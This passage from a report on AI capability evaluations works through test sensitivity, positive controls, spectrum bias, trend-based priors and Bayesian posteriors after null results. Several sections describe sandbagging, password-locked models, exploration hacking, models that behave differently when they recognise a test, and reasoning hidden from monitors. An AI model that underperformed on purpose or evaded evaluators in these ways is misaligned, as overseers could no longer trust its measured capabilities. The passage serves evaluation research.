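| Llama-3.3-70B | +11.3 | +3.5 | +58.0 |
| Mistral-24B | +6.5 | −8.7 | +40.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −5.0 | +4.1 | +12.9 |

Fine-tuning results also varied from run to run. Full fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 64% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so a tester who ran it once could easily have missed the ability. Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results by adjusting only a small set of attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. They chose the heads whose connections to other heads weakened most when the model underperformed. This brought Qwen3-32B to 70%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point.

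Prefilling the answer brought two password-locked Mistral models to 57% and 50%, whereas full fine-tuning brought them to only 28% and 18%. This reverses the ranking from the contest and the 2024 results, in which training was the dependable method. An evaluator therefore can't take a method's success on one family of models as its sensitivity on another.

A method's sensitivity is the share of capable models that it finds, which is also different from the share of hidden performance that it recovers. If "capable" means scoring at least 60% on MMLU, all four models in the table are capable, because each exceeded that score when Niyigaba and colleagues adjusted the attention heads. Going by average scores, prefilling would have found one of the four and low-cost fine-tuning three. At a threshold of 50%, fine-tuning would have found all four.

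### How many controls are enough?

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting the five in a practice round, and a single team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. A short calculation supports them. If a test finds the capability in all n of its positive controls, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is the value of s for which such a run would happen 5% of the time:

s^n = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/n).

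This is equivalent to the rule of three, which puts the miss rate below about 3/n. In the contest, one-demonstration training had two finds in two controls, which gives a lower bound on sensitivity of only 22%. Longer runs of finds give higher bounds. The last two columns of the table assume no false positives and a prior of 50%.

| Controls, all found | Lower bound on s | Highest likelihood ratio of a null result | Highest posterior |
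|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.45 | 31% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.26 | 21% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.14 | 12% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 finds in 299 controls. If the test misses one, it takes 473 controls. A single miss also lowers the bound on sensitivity considerably in small samples, from 74% with 10 finds in 10 controls to 61% with 9. These bounds are pessimistic by design, and an evaluator who wants a best estimate has to average over the plausible values of s.

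Uncertainty about false positives weakens the evidence a little further. If none of ten negative controls passes, the upper bound on f is 26%. Combining that with a sensitivity of 74% raises the likelihood ratio from 0.26 to 0.35.

Each control has to be a separate model. Putting a thousand questions to one locked model measures precisely how well the method works on that model, but gives little evidence about other models. Using variants of the same model has much the same problem. The eleven locked models that Le and colleagues unlocked would give a lower bound of 76% on sensitivity if they counted as independent controls. But they come from only three families, and if all the models in a family respond alike, the bound is 37%. Controls alone can't support a claimed miss rate of 1%, because that would take 299 independent models with the same dangerous capability, and nobody is likely to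 have that many.

### Why controls may be easier to detect

A larger sample would not help if the controls differ from the models the evaluator is worried about. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure a test's sensitivity on patients with a confirmed disease and its false-positive rate on healthy people. In the words of *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Both groups are unusually easy to classify, so the test looks better than it will in a clinic, an effect called spectrum bias. The article cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated performance threefold compared with drawing both groups from a single population.

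Researchers sometimes have little choice but to recruit separate groups. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, did so to compare hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss is rare at that age. They note that this design is generally acceptable only for a first look at a test's accuracy. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are in a similar position because they can't draw a random sample of models and wait to see which turn out to be dangerous.

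The bias doesn't always show up. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports that leaving out four studies with separate control groups did not materially change a test's estimated overall accuracy. But the five remaining studies gave a sensitivity of 80% with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%, which is wide enough that a moderate bias could easily have been missed.

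Suppose, for example, that easy controls triple the odds of detection. A measured sensitivity of 90% would then correspond to a true sensitivity of 75%, so the true miss rate would be 25% while the evaluator would believe it was 10%.

Natural controls are especially prone to this bias. The evaluator knows these models are capable because an earlier test found the capability, so the controls exclude models whose ability is hard to elicit. If the new test resembles the old one, its measured sensitivity will be close to 100% almost regardless of its true sensitivity.

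Locked models avoid that problem, but they may be easy to unlock for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a lock can be a simple rule, whereas a naturally hidden ability might depend on the context in complicated ways. The hidden skill may also have been easier to access in their models than it would be in a real one. A real model might never produce the occasional good answer that reinforcement learning needs to build on. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

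Taylor and colleagues add that a real sandbagger might be harder to catch than their controls, because it could adapt to the testers' methods. They say it could also be easier to catch. The controls underperformed by reflex and left no trace of a plan in their written reasoning, whereas a real sandbagger might have to work out when and how to underperform in reasoning that testers could read. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because there is no collection of real sandbagging models to compare with the controls.

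A model's awareness of being tested can widen the difference between measured and true sensitivity. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists this awareness among the reasons tests may become less sensitive as models become more dangerous. Suppose that a test finds 90% of the capable models that don't recognise it and 20% of those that do. If none of the controls recognise the test, the measured sensitivity is 90%. If 30% of the capable models in the real population recognise it, the true sensitivity is 69%, and the test misses 31% of capable models instead of the measured 10%.

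Awareness could also weaken the training that worked so well in the contest. Taylor and colleagues describe how a model might perform well on tasks it recognises as training but still conceal its ability elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might fail so consistently that there are no good answers to reward, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking.

Le and colleagues tried a control of this type, a small model that answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary use and 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Their method recovered 99% of the difference in this model and nearly all of it in two others. In a version that wrote longer answers, the concealment was spread across the text, and in three of four runs no edit both recovered the ability and kept the writing fluent. They have not tested the method on sandbagging that arose naturally.

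### Models that only just qualify

An honest model can also be hard to detect if it barely meets the definition of "capable". Similarly, severe disease is usually easier to diagnose than mild disease. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study of police examiners who judged whether people had taken drugs. For every drug given at different doses, the examiners were less accurate with people on the lower dose. The study nevertheless highlighted its results for doses three and six times the usual prescription.

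Bova and colleagues put this into a formula. They place all danger on a single scale, where y is the model's true level and y* is the threshold. The evaluator runs tests at many levels and takes the highest level at which a test detects danger as the estimate of y. Tests above the model's true level never detect danger, so there are no false positives. If y is above y*, the evaluator misses this only when every test between y* and y fails to detect danger.

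Let r(u) be the rate at which the tests detect danger around level u. The tests in a thin slice of the scale, of width du, detect the danger with probability r(u) du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the slices between the threshold and the model's level gives

miss rate = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral running from y* to y. If the detection rate is constant, this becomes

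miss rate = exp(−r × excess),

where the excess is y − y*, the distance by which the model exceeds the threshold.

In their worked example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce their results, and give these miss rates:

| Excess over the threshold | Miss rate, r = 0.5 | Miss rate, r = 2 |
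|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.005% |

Both sets of tests nearly always detect a model at the top of the scale but usually miss one just over the threshold. If a developer tests every new version, its first capable model will tend to be close to the threshold, where the tests are least sensitive. Later versions are easier to detect. If the danger rises by one unit with each version, the better tests detect the crossing about half a version late on average, and the weaker tests about one and a half versions late.

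The evaluator also needs tests for levels well above the threshold. Bova and colleagues consider a case where the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing a model at the top of the scale then rises to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones.

A test therefore has no single sensitivity. The s in the likelihood ratio is an average over all the models that might be capable, and it depends on how far they tend to exceed the threshold. If the excess follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that small excesses are more common than large ones, the average miss rate is

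1/(1 + rm).

With r at 2, controls that exceed the threshold by 5 units on average have a miss rate of 9%, while new models that exceed it by half a unit on average have a miss rate of 50%. An evaluator who initially put the probability that a new model has the capability at 50%, and used the controls' miss rate, would lower it to 8% after a null result. The correct figure is 33%.

Choosing controls closer to the threshold would reduce this error. If the evaluator has only strong controls, the formula can be used to correct roughly for it. For example, if a test finds 90% of controls whose excess is 2, the implied detection rate is −ln(0.1)/2, or about 1.15, and the predicted miss rate at an excess of 0.5 is 56%.

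The correction assumes that r is constant, and Bova and colleagues doubt that their assumptions hold in practice. Published evaluations report pass rates on mixed sets of tasks, which can't be converted directly into a detection rate at each level of danger. Real tests can also produce false positives. If more dangerous models are better at concealing what they can do, r falls as y rises, and a model far above the threshold might be no easier to catch than one just over it. Evaluators could check for this by running controls at several distances from the threshold and comparing how many they detect at each.

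## How do scaling trends set the prior probability?

Every prior so far has been invented, usually 40% or 50%. For a real model, an evaluator can start from how earlier models performed, because AI capabilities have improved steadily enough to allow a rough forecast of the next model's abilities.

### From a forecast to a probability

Suppose that a single scale measures the ability in question, and that a model counts as capable if it lies above a danger threshold on that scale. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the prior probability that the new model is capable is

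π = Φ((forecast − threshold)/error).

The forecast is the new model's ability according to the trend. The threshold is the lowest ability that counts as capable, and the error is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. All three must be in the same units. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The formula works because the model's true ability can be written as forecast + error × Z, where Z follows a standard normal distribution. The model exceeds the threshold when Z is greater than (threshold − forecast)/error. Because the distribution is symmetrical around zero, the probability of that is Φ((forecast − threshold)/error).

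A forecast at the threshold gives a prior of 50%. A forecast one standard deviation below the threshold gives 16%, and two below gives 2.3%. A larger standard deviation moves the prior towards 50%, so an evaluator can justify a very low prior only with a precise forecast that is well below the threshold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A scale for the formula has to cover models released years apart, which no single benchmark does, since good models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

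score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, was set to zero. The other values were then fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates, uses the same method with a rescaled range.

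On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A line with one bend fits the history better than a straight line. Its slope was 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards.

Progress may have sped up again since. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities on the index have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's published chart also allows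 more than one reading. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter who cites a current trend of 29 index points a year finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data quite well. An evaluator who accepts this reading would forecast less progress over the next six months than one who extends the steeper line.

### METR's time horizon

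Index points are hard to relate to a danger threshold because it is unclear what a model with a capability of 3 can do. Time horizons are easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

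*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

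The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

predicts METR's horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variance in their logarithms (an R² of 0.85). For GPT-5 it gives 181, which in minutes is about three hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. At 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that horizons grow 7.6-fold annually, or double about every four months.

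### A threshold of 40 hours

Suppose a hacking capability becomes dangerous once a model has a time horizon of 40 hours. A new model's predecessor, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 10 hours. Horizons grow exponentially, so we measure their growth in doublings, and the new model needs two doublings to reach the threshold. We assume a forecast error of one doubling.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, there are 6/3.6, or 1.67, doublings in six months, so the forecast is 32 hours and the prior is Φ((1.67 − 2)/1), or 37%. With a doubling time of seven months, there are 0.86 doublings in six months, so the forecast is 18 hours and the prior is Φ((0.86 − 2)/1), or 13%.

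The testers now try to elicit the capability, using a test with a sensitivity s of 0.5 and no false positives, and get a null result. The odds halve in both cases. The probability that the model is capable falls from 37% to 23% with the faster trend, and from 13% to 7% with the slower one. The same calculation with smaller and larger forecast errors gives these figures:

| Forecast error | Prior, 3.6-month doubling | After a null result | Prior, 7-month doubling | After a null result |
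|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 25% | 14% | 1% | 0.6% |
| One doubling | 37% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| Two doublings | 43% | 28% | 28% | 17% |

The choice of trend greatly affects the prior if the forecast is precise. It matters much less when the forecast error is two doublings, because both trends then give priors close to 50%.

An evaluator working in late 2026 has little reason to use the seven-month figure, which averages over years of slower progress. But even an up-to-date prior soon becomes outdated. If the developer took a year instead of six months to produce the new model, the 3.6-month trend would imply a horizon of 101 hours and a prior of 91%.

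The 40-hour threshold also hides some variation between tasks. METR notes that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a horizon of exactly 40 hours might complete one dangerous 40-hour project every time and always fail at another. If the threat involves one particular project, the evaluator should add this variation to the forecast error.

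### How large the forecast error should be

Part of the forecast error comes from measuring the predecessor. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If the uncertainty is roughly normal in doublings, that interval implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. Adding half a doubling of independent uncertainty about the pace of progress brings the total to about 1.1 doublings, so the example's error of one doubling is realistic for a forecast that starts from a single model measured this imprecisely. Fitting a trend line through many models averages out some of this noise.

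Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR warned that its older task set was unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, but it had timed humans on only 5 of the enlarged set's 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

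Errors in the human times can also shift every model's horizon in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It also found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. In the example, that would put the prior from the 3.6-month trend anywhere from 6% to 81%. Much of this error would cancel out if the evaluator set the 40-hour threshold by timing the same kind of people on the dangerous task.

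Past forecasts give a more direct estimate of the error. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, which could have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The table compares these forecasts and two simple extrapolations from GPT-5's horizon with METR's later figures.

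| Forecast | Predicted horizon | METR's later figure | Miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| Seven-month doubling from GPT-5 to November 2026 | 10 hours | 27 hours | 1.4 too low |
| Index growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 to November 2026 | 29 hours | 27 hours | 0.1 too high |
| Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours (November) | 0.2 too low |
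| Cotra's March forecast for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | 27 hours (November) | At least 1.9 too high |

The comparison is rough, because METR's 27-hour figure comes from new tasks and covers only public models. Two of the forecasts were very close, probably with some luck, and the others missed by one to two doublings. Cotra's January forecast put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40, which implies a typical error of about 0.84 doublings. The outcome fell well within that range.

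Changes in the pace of progress cause many of the larger forecasting errors. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because models trained to reason at length appeared soon afterward. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* correctly described growth of about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but growth was still tenfold a year as of November.

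A change in the pace of progress is hard to recognise while it is happening. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An evaluator who gave acceleration a 20% chance before the alarm should give it about 40% afterwards, and so should still consider the old pace more likely.

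### When the dangerous skill has its own trend

The calculation also assumes that the dangerous skill improves along with the measured ones. Ho and colleagues use a single number for all skills because it is simple, but they show that Claude models score higher than their index values predict on a coding benchmark and lower on one that requires interpreting images. Individual benchmarks also correlate less closely with time horizons than the whole index does. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and for some the fitted line was less accurate than predicting the average every time.

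Different skills can also improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on skills that are harder to check. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

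The ability to reason without writing anything out would let models plan without leaving anything for a monitor to read, but it has grown much more slowly than METR's trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured how long a task models can complete this way, and found that this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year. In the 40-hour example, a skill with a one-year doubling time would have a prior of 7%, compared with 37% on METR's current trend.

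Even within software, a horizon measured on tidy benchmark tasks may not carry over to real projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the index with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far more than any forecast error discussed so far. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that no model could have completed, and Naam addresses this objection. The comparison still shows that the threshold and the forecast must refer to the same kind of work. A 40-hour intrusion into a messy, defended network might correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale, and the prior would then be far below 37%.

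Forecasting is harder still in biology, because no comparable horizon exists for helping a novice make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes forecasting from experiments that measure how much past models improved people's performance on harmful tasks. A regression would relate that improvement to the models' scores on public benchmarks, and the evaluator would then predict the effect of a new version from its scores alone. The evaluator would still run trials with people as spot checks, and whenever the prediction passed a set limit. The experiments have to use harmless proxy tasks, which don't always predict the real skill. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an R² above 0.25 as the minimum for one task to count as predicting another. A predictor that barely met this standard would reduce the forecast error by only 13%, because √(1 − 0.25) is 0.87.

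### Abrupt gains and the choice of scale

A smooth trend in general ability can produce a sudden change on a particular test. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a score rises from 5% to 95% as capability increases by 5.9/α units. If α is 30, a steep value made up for illustration, the rise takes about 0.2 units, or four months of progress at their average rate. The sudden change in OpenAI models' results on AISI's Zero Energy range may be an example.

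The formula for the prior can handle such jumps if the evaluator knows where on the scale they occur. For a test that no model has passed, the evaluator mostly has to guess. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. An evaluator who makes the same mistake with a danger threshold will set it too high and the prior too low. The evaluator can at least include uncertainty about the threshold in the error. Combining one doubling of threshold uncertainty with one doubling of forecast error gives √2 (about 1.4) doublings, which raises the example's priors from 37% to 41% and from 13% to 21%.

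In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the deeper objection that no scale of AI ability has units of constant size. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Whether a model exceeds a threshold depends only on order, so the prior makes sense on any scale that preserves that order. The forecast is more vulnerable to the objection, because extending a straight line assumes that the next unit of ability will take as long to gain as the last.

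METR's data contain some evidence that equal multiples of human task time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally easy for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models that were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would overestimate how quickly later models go from 10 hours to 40.

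The trend also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Six months of progress would bring 3.2 doublings under the first definition and 0.9 under the second, so the evaluator has to use the same definition for the trend and the threshold.

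### Trend scores that are too low

Any trend built from test scores has the same weaknesses as the tests. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose an agent program for each model and checks whether the model had enough tokens, which should prevent the worst underestimates. Other scores come from less careful set-ups, and Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark settings often differ from those in real use. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget extended the best models' 80% horizon by 2.8 doublings.

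If poor elicitation understates every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct but the forecast starts too low. In the 40-hour example, if the predecessor's real horizon was 20 hours instead of 10, the prior rises from 37% to 75% with the faster trend and from 13% to 44% with the slower one. If newer models gain more from better elicitation, as they did from larger budgets on some benchmarks, measured progress is also slower than real progress.

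### Counting the same test twice

The prior has to describe what the evaluator believed before the null result. An evaluator can easily break this rule by accident once the new model has benchmark scores. If the evaluator calculates the model's index value from benchmarks that include the hacking test, uses that value as the forecast, and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for failing the hacking test, the failure lowers the probability twice.

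In the example, the null result correctly lowers the probability from 37% to 23%. If the evaluator starts from 23%, which already reflects that result, and applies the likelihood ratio of 0.5 again, the probability falls to 13%. In practice, one test among dozens has less influence on an index, so the error would be smaller. The evaluator can avoid the error by leaving the danger test out of the index, or by including it and not applying the likelihood ratio. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem within their index, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

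An evaluator can use the predecessor's score on the danger test in the forecast without counting any evidence twice, because it isn't the new model's result. But if the test set-up lacks a tool that the task requires, it will have understated the predecessor's ability and will also fail to elicit the new model's. The prior is then too low, and the null result is weaker evidence against the capability than the evaluator assumes. A forecast based on tests with different set-ups would be less likely to have the same flaw.

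### Expert judgement and cautious defaults

An expert can supply the prior without a formula. Cotra's January forecast put the 80th percentile at 40 hours, which gave a 20% chance that the best model would exceed a 40-hour threshold by the end of the year. Experts can also use evidence that a trend leaves out, such as a new training method, but they may react too strongly to a single surprise. If 100 hours was Cotra's new median in March and the uncertainty was no wider than in January, the probability of exceeding 40 hours had risen to about 94% in seven weeks. METR's November figure is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one.

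Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that too few forecasts about AI have come due for anyone to know whose are reliable. They add that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They recommend preparing for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences, without relying on a precise probability. They are writing about the arrival of human-level AI, but an evaluator could take the same approach to a single capability by planning as if the model had it. That would set the prior aside, since no null result can lower a probability of 100%.

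A less drastic option is a fixed default of 50% when there is no relevant trend. In the example, a null result would lower it to 33%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to set the default high. But 50% is cautious only for a model whose forecast lies below the threshold. It is far too low for the model that arrives after a year instead of six months, with a forecast of 101 hours.

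## What posterior probabilities result?

With a prior for the model and a sensitivity for the test, an evaluator can calculate how likely it is that a model that failed is capable after all. If the test has no false positives, every incapable model fails, and these make up a share 1 − π of all models. Capable models that the test misses make up a share π(1 − s). The posterior is the missed share divided by the share of all models that fail:

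posterior = π(1 − s)/(π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

| Prior π | s = 20% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% | 3.8% |

From one row to the next, the model stays the same and the test improves. From an even prior, raising the sensitivity from 20% to 50% lowers the posterior only from 44% to 33%. Raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the posterior from 9% to 1%, because the posterior odds are proportional to the miss rate, which falls tenfold.

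Each column shows the same test applied to different models. A failed test with 50% sensitivity halves the odds in every row. That nearly halves a probability of 5% but lowers a probability of 80% only to 67%. After the same failed test, the capability therefore remains most probable in the models that worried the evaluator most beforehand.

The posteriors in two opposite corners of the table are both about 4%. One results from a poor test of a model that was thought almost certain to lack the capability before testing, and the other from an excellent test of a model that was thought likely to have it. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a developer publishes only the posterior, so they also need the prior and the likelihood ratio.

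A false-positive rate of 5% would add at most 1.3 percentage points to any posterior in the table.

### Three cases

The inputs in these cases are illustrations. Each case imagines 1,000 models that look alike to the evaluator before the test.

Suppose a developer has built a small, cheap model well behind the leading ones. The trend forecast puts it 1.6 standard deviations below the danger threshold, which gives a prior of 5%. The testers use a thorough procedure that detected nine in ten of its positive controls, so s is 0.9. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are capable, and the test detects 45 of them and misses 5. It also finds nothing in the 950 incapable models, so the posterior after a failed attempt is 5/955, or 0.5%. The odds were already low at 1:19, and the test lowered them tenfold to 1:190.

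Suppose that the model is a leading one and that its forecast lies exactly on the threshold, so the prior is 50%. The testers are competent, but they have a few weeks and a limited computing budget, and s is 0.4. Of 1,000 such models, 500 are capable. The test detects the capability in 200 of these and misses it in 300. It also finds nothing in the 500 incapable models, so 800 attempts fail in total, and the posterior is 300/800, or 37.5%. A failed attempt therefore lowers the probability by 12.5 percentage points, which is not enough for the evaluator to plan as if the capability were absent.

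Finally, suppose the same testers apply the same procedure to a model that the forecast puts 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, perhaps because its predecessor came close to qualifying. The prior is then 80%. Of 1,000 such models, 800 are capable, and the test misses 480 of them. The other 200 are incapable, so the posterior is 480/680, or 71%.

In this last case, the developer could truthfully report that its testers found no sign of the capability, and the model would still probably have it. A second null result from an equally sensitive, independent test would lower the probability to 59%, and a third would lower it to 46%.

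### The miss rate needed for a 1% posterior

An evaluator can also start from the posterior that would be acceptable and calculate how good the test has to be. If q is the target, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

q/(1 − q) = (1 − s) × π/(1 − π),

and solving for the miss rate gives

1 − s = [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − π)/π].

With a target of 1%, the first factor is 0.0101. At even prior odds the second factor is 1, so the miss rate can be at most about 1%. At a prior of 80% the second factor is 1/4, which lowers the limit to about 0.25%. The last column of the table gives the number of positive controls needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low, assuming the test detects the capability in every one.

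| Prior | Highest miss rate for a 1% posterior | Lowest sensitivity | Controls, all found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 81% | 15 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 96% | 73 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 99% | 296 |
| 80% | 0.25% | 99.75% | 1,185 |

Only the first row looks achievable with controls alone.

Repeating a mediocre test is an alternative in principle. With a sensitivity of 0.4, nine independent null results would bring the posterior down from 50% to 1%, because 0.6 to the ninth power is about 0.01. From 80%, it would take twelve. But if the set-up always misses the capability in as few as 2% of capable models, no number of repetitions will bring a prior of 50% down to 1%.

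### A sequence of models

Developers usually test each new model after testing its predecessor, so the posterior for one model becomes part of the prior for the next. Take the leading model with the even prior, whose null result left a 37.5% chance that it was capable. Suppose that its successor keeps the capability if the predecessor had it, and has a 30% chance of gaining it otherwise. The successor's prior is

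0.375 + 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.5625,

or 56%. The testers use the same procedure, with s at 0.4, and get another null result. The posterior is 0.3375/(0.3375 + 0.4375), or 44%.

The evaluator is more worried after two null results in a row than after one. The second result lowered the probability from 56% to 44%, but the improvement between the models had already raised it by more.

To see where such a sequence leads, let o be the odds after the latest null result and g the chance that a successor gains a capability its predecessor lacked. The successor's prior odds are (o + g)/(1 − g), and a null result multiplies them by the miss rate:

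new odds = (1 − s)(o + g)/(1 − g).

If the test has a sensitivity (s) of 0.4 and each new generation has a 0.3 chance (g) of gaining the capability, the odds that the latest model is capable climb towards 1.8, a probability of 64%, as null results accumulate. With the same g, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would hold the probability to about 5%. If g is at least as large as s, the odds grow without limit, and after a long enough run of null results the latest model is almost certainly capable.

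These figures assume that the second miss is independent of the first, so a capable model that the first test missed still has a 40% chance of detection in the next. That is optimistic if the testers reuse the same tools and prompts. At the opposite extreme, the set-up works either on every capable model or on none, with a 60% chance that it works on none. The first null result is then as informative as before, but later ones are weaker evidence, because the first has made it more likely that the set-up doesn't work.

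| Model | Prior, independent misses | After a null result, independent misses | After a null result, fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Second | 56% | 44% | 53% |
| Third | 60% | 48% | 65% |
| Fourth | 64% | 51% | 74% |

Shared causes of failure therefore raise the posterior, but some changes between tests lower it. The testers might fix a flaw they noticed the first time, or the successor might exceed the threshold by more than its predecessor did, making it easier to detect. If the second test detected 80% of the models that inherited the capability but still only 40% of those that had just gained it, the posterior for the second model would be 30% instead of 44%.

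### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains a null result of this kind. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks of every severity, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

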